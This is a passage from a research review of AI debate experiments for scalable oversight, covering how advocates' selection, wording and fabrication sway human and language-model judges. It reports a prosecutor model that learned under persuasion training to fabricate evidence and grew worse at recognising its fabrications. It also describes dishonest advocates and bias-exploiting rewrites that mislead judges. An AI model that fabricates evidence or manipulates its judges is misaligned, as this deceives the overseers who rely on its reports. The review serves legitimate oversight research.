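The debates over handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 match the theory most closely, because the programs could influence the judge only by choosing which true pixels to reveal. With four pixels, the judge recognised 48.2% of digits from randomly chosen pixels, while the honest program won 85.2% of debates. Moving second helped the honest program slightly, as it does in feature debate. With six pixels, it won 90.4% of debates when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Requiring the dishonest program to name its digit in advance made a larger difference. Without that rule, the honest program's success rate with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%, because the dishonest program could win with any wrong digit that the pixels happened to suggest.

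That experiment compared debate with random pixels, and a 2026 follow-up added a comparison with a lone advocate. The follow-up divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. The judge was again a classifier trained on random selections. The lone advocate searched all 58,905 selections of four cells and argued for whichever answer it could make the judge most confident in. In a debate, the first advocate named an answer and an opponent tried to lower the judge's confidence in it. They took turns uncovering cells, two each, and both played perfectly.

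The table shows how often the answer was right. The second column gives the answer the judge favoured on average over all selections, with no advocate involved:

| Images | Average over all selections | Lone advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Colour photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

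For the altered sets, the researchers removed the simple statistical differences between classes, so the judge had to rely on subtler patterns. On about half of the altered clothing images, some selection gave the judge higher confidence in a wrong answer than any selection could give it in the right one. But some selection also nearly always led the judge to the right answer. When the researchers picked the four cells that best supported the answer of a classifier with access to the whole image, the judge was right 96.8% of the time.

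An opponent undid most of the damage done by the first advocate but rarely raised accuracy much above the average over all selections. The researchers concluded that the opponent mainly kept the first advocate away from rare, misleading selections. This result may depend on the use of images, because random cells from a picture usually point towards the right answer, while random lines from a book would seldom help answer a question about it.

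These judges took the cells at face value. The researchers also trained judges on cells that advocates had chosen, so they could learn what an interested party's choice implies. When such a judge also knew which answer the first advocate was claiming, adding an opponent made little difference to its accuracy. On the altered clothing images, the judge was right 75.5% of the time with a lone advocate and 75.3% to 76.1% of the time in debates where each side moved once. These advocates searched only 1,296 selections, so these figures can be compared only roughly with the earlier 50.6%. Still, the result fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that a sophisticated decision-maker may not need competing parties.

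The trained judges also used information about which advocate had revealed each cell. In one version of the digit debates, where the judge did not know the claimed answer, it was right 92.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 87.0% when the researchers hid who had revealed each cell. A judge that took the revealed cells at face value would have done equally well in both cases.

### One advocate or two before human judges

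The clearest comparison between one advocate and two with human judges comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views. They assessed factual claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. In another 448, two AI advisers argued opposite sides. The advisers had relevant sources to cite, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

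| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Two advisers, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Two advisers, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| One adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Two advisers, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |

The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for mainstream judges. For sceptical judges it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

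A lone adviser often changed judges' answers, especially when arguing for the right one. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 74.7% switched when the adviser argued for the right one, while 50.7% of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

Judges who heard one adviser were also too confident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after a debate. Someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

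If both sides can show everything, a face-value judge reaches the total-evidence posterior. In this experiment, nearly 30% of verdicts were still wrong after a debate. The advisers may have left out relevant passages in the time they had, or the judges may have misread the passages they saw. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the advisers chose their evidence and their wording together.

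### Do judges notice what is missing?

People seem to be sceptical of selected evidence, but not fully. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, model two opposed advocates before a judge who ignores selection. They cite disclosure experiments by Jin and colleagues (2021) and Farina and colleagues (2026) as evidence that people are not sceptical enough, but not as evidence that people ignore selection entirely.

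Language models may come closer to taking selected evidence at face value. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one judge scored 0.89 on content that was present in the notes. It scored 0.518 on omissions with its original instructions, which said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line did not help, and telling the judge to report omissions raised the score only to 0.556. Even then, when shown a single note, it detected an omission in only 25.6% of cases. A judge that misses omissions when told to look for them is unlikely to draw the right inference from what an advocate leaves out.

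A judge with no relevant evidence should stay at its prior, but language models sometimes give a verdict anyway. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested models on 300 claims, withholding the evidence for each and supplying only items written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still ruled on 43 claims, and 27 of its verdicts matched the reference answer. One with 27 billion parameters ruled on 21, of which 17 matched. The models may have remembered something about the claims or guessed from their wording, so an analyst can't assume that such a judge starts from the prior written in the network, and should first measure its verdict on an empty selection.

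### Judges who misread a complete record

Full disclosure removes the problem of selection, but the judge still has to weigh the evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four language models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The models saw the evidence on both sides and could answer "conflicting", which the instructions strongly encouraged and illustrated with three worked examples. They still ruled for one side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims, depending on the model. With neutral instructions, they did so on 59.3% to 64.4%.

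One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three earlier models, given both parts, classified the claim as refuted with an average confidence of 0.96.

Two of the models could often recognise the conflict. When Xu asked about the same evidence in a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra identified material support on both sides for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The test was too unreliable on the other two models to support a conclusion.

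These error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed. A judge can also choose a one-sided label without having updated badly. For example, a judge who gives a claim a probability of 0.2 after weighing mixed evidence might reasonably call it refuted if the instructions did not say otherwise. Asking judges for probabilities would show more clearly whether they had ignored part of the evidence.

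Mathematics and programming problems isolate reasoning more completely, because the judge can see the whole problem. An ideal Bayesian judge would already know the answer, so no choice of arguments could change its mind and the reachable interval would have zero width. Real judges do change their minds. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution and a second model commented on it before a weaker judge ruled. Compared with having the proposer explain its solution without a critic, this improved the judge's accuracy by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear gain on code or mathematics, and gpt-oss-20B showed none on code. These judges tended to summarise the arguments without checking them, and made simple arithmetic mistakes when they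 did check.

Even a judge that benefited relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop could reflect harder problems, since critics make more mistakes on those. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. On one set of logic puzzles, the judge scored 0.906 with rebuttals and 0.896 without.

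The critic could agree with the proposer, so the setup was not a contest between opposed advocates. One commenter objected that it was closer to giving a grader an assistant, and that the main accuracy measure might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with two further measures that still showed the gains. But the result is only weak evidence about an opponent whose only aim is to win.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two models work together instead of competing. They start with different answers to an expert-level question. In each round they look for the premise or step on which they disagree, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge sees the exchange and gives the final answer. On three sets of difficult questions, judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% after a standard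 debate, in which neither model could change its answer. In the paper's formal setup, one of the two starting answers is always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would average 50%.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the stronger models settling the question themselves. Jiang and colleagues, who assume that both models are honest, show that when the two models usually reach agreement, the final accuracy depends mainly on them and only weakly on the judge. An advocate could instead refuse to concede, or draw attention to a crux that favours its side. The method therefore helps a judge who can't follow a complicated dispute, but it doesn't protect the judge from someone who withholds findings.

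### Wording, order and invention

An advocate can also influence a judge without leaving anything out. The models that Giannouris and colleagues tested kept more than 98% of the facts even when they had a goal to promote, but a model can still soften an adverse fact, for example by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A face-value judge would respond the same way with or without the word "just".

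*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge debates, using 369 participants and four detective stories. Each participant read a debate between two AI advocates, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and then chose between them. Both advocates drew on the same story and were told not to invent facts. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using technical jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. Half of these rewrites helped the advocate who was right and half helped the one who was wrong.

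The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language-model judges and had pushed none the other way, so typical jargon or padding might have less effect. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so some of the effect of length could have come from content.

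Participants were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that advocate spoke second. This looks like the reverse of the second-mover advantage in feature debate, but each story had a fixed speaking order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The pair where the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. The 8.6-point shift does not have this weakness, because the researchers manipulated both sides of every story.

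A reachable interval would not reflect any of that shift, because jargon and padding leave the findings unchanged. Even if every selection of facts from a story pointed to the same suspect and the interval were very narrow, the wording could change some readers' verdicts. The interval's bound on error, which holds for an ideal judge, can therefore fail for a human one.

Recognising the manipulation may help people resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations such as motive. But people who were better at the task may simply have been more likely to notice the manipulation and use physical evidence, so these differences do not show that training would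 work.

Training an advocate to persuade can also lead it to break the rule that its evidence must be true. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of London criminal trials from 1674 to 1913. One language model acted as prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and another acted as juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor for raising that probability, trained it on 1,121 cases and tested it on 100 others.

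Against a juror who started at 0.1, one prosecutor raised the juror's probability of guilt by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims also rose from about one per case to more than six. In an 1804 murder case, where the victim had worn white clothes during a ghost scare, it fabricated the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The prosecutors did not always recognise their own fabrications. Later versions were worse at recognising fabricated claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial.

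Telling an advocate to stay within the evidence was not enough. Combining penalties for misconduct with guidance and examples of honest persuasion best balanced persuasiveness and honesty. The interval of reachable posteriors limits the advocate only if someone checks each claim against the list of findings.

### Comparing intervals with verdicts

No published study appears to have computed a reachable interval and compared it with the verdicts of people or language models. The 2026 image experiment came nearest. Its researchers calculated the frozen classifier's verdict for every selection of four cells, on all 10,000 test images in each set. That is enough to find both extremes under the four-cell limit, but they reported accuracy instead of intervals. The observed verdicts would also have fallen within those intervals automatically, because the same classifier supplied both the calculated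 and the observed verdicts.

For other judges, an analyst could build a network of the case or ask the judge for its probability after each possible selection. The experiments differ in how well they would allow this:

| Experiment | What it tests | Could one compute an interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Digit debates, 2018 | Selection | Yes, by running the classifier on sets of pixels |
| Image debates, 2026 | Selection | Yes, from verdicts already calculated |
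| Rahman and colleagues | Selection, presentation and reasoning together | Only after listing the findings in the advisers' sources |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Reasoning about omissions | No, because the judges checked notes and did not assess a hypothesis |
| *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* | Reasoning without relevant evidence | Yes, if the judges reported probabilities |
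| Xu | Reasoning on a full record | Yes, by showing the judge each subset of the evidence |
| Elasky and colleagues | Reasoning | Zero width for an ideal judge |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reasoning | No, because the models exchange arguments and not a fixed list of findings |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly presentation | Yes, from the facts of each story, but it would miss the effect of wording |
| Wei and colleagues | Selection, presentation and fabrication | Yes, from the fixed list of evidence |

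The London trials would suit a first test. For a case with ten items of evidence, a researcher could show the juror each of the 1,024 selections as a plain list and record the juror's probability of conviction. Averaging over several random orders would reduce the effect of order. Suppose the highest result was 0.70 and a trained prosecutor reached 0.96. Selection alone could then raise the probability to at most 0.70, and the remaining 0.26 would have to come from wording, repeated pressure or invented evidence.

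The same test is harder with people because they can't forget one selection before judging the next, so each selection needs its own group. Four findings would require sixteen groups, or 1,600 people at 100 per group. If each person gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the standard error for a group could be as large as five percentage points. As with simulated posteriors, the researcher would have to test the winning selection again, this time on new participants.
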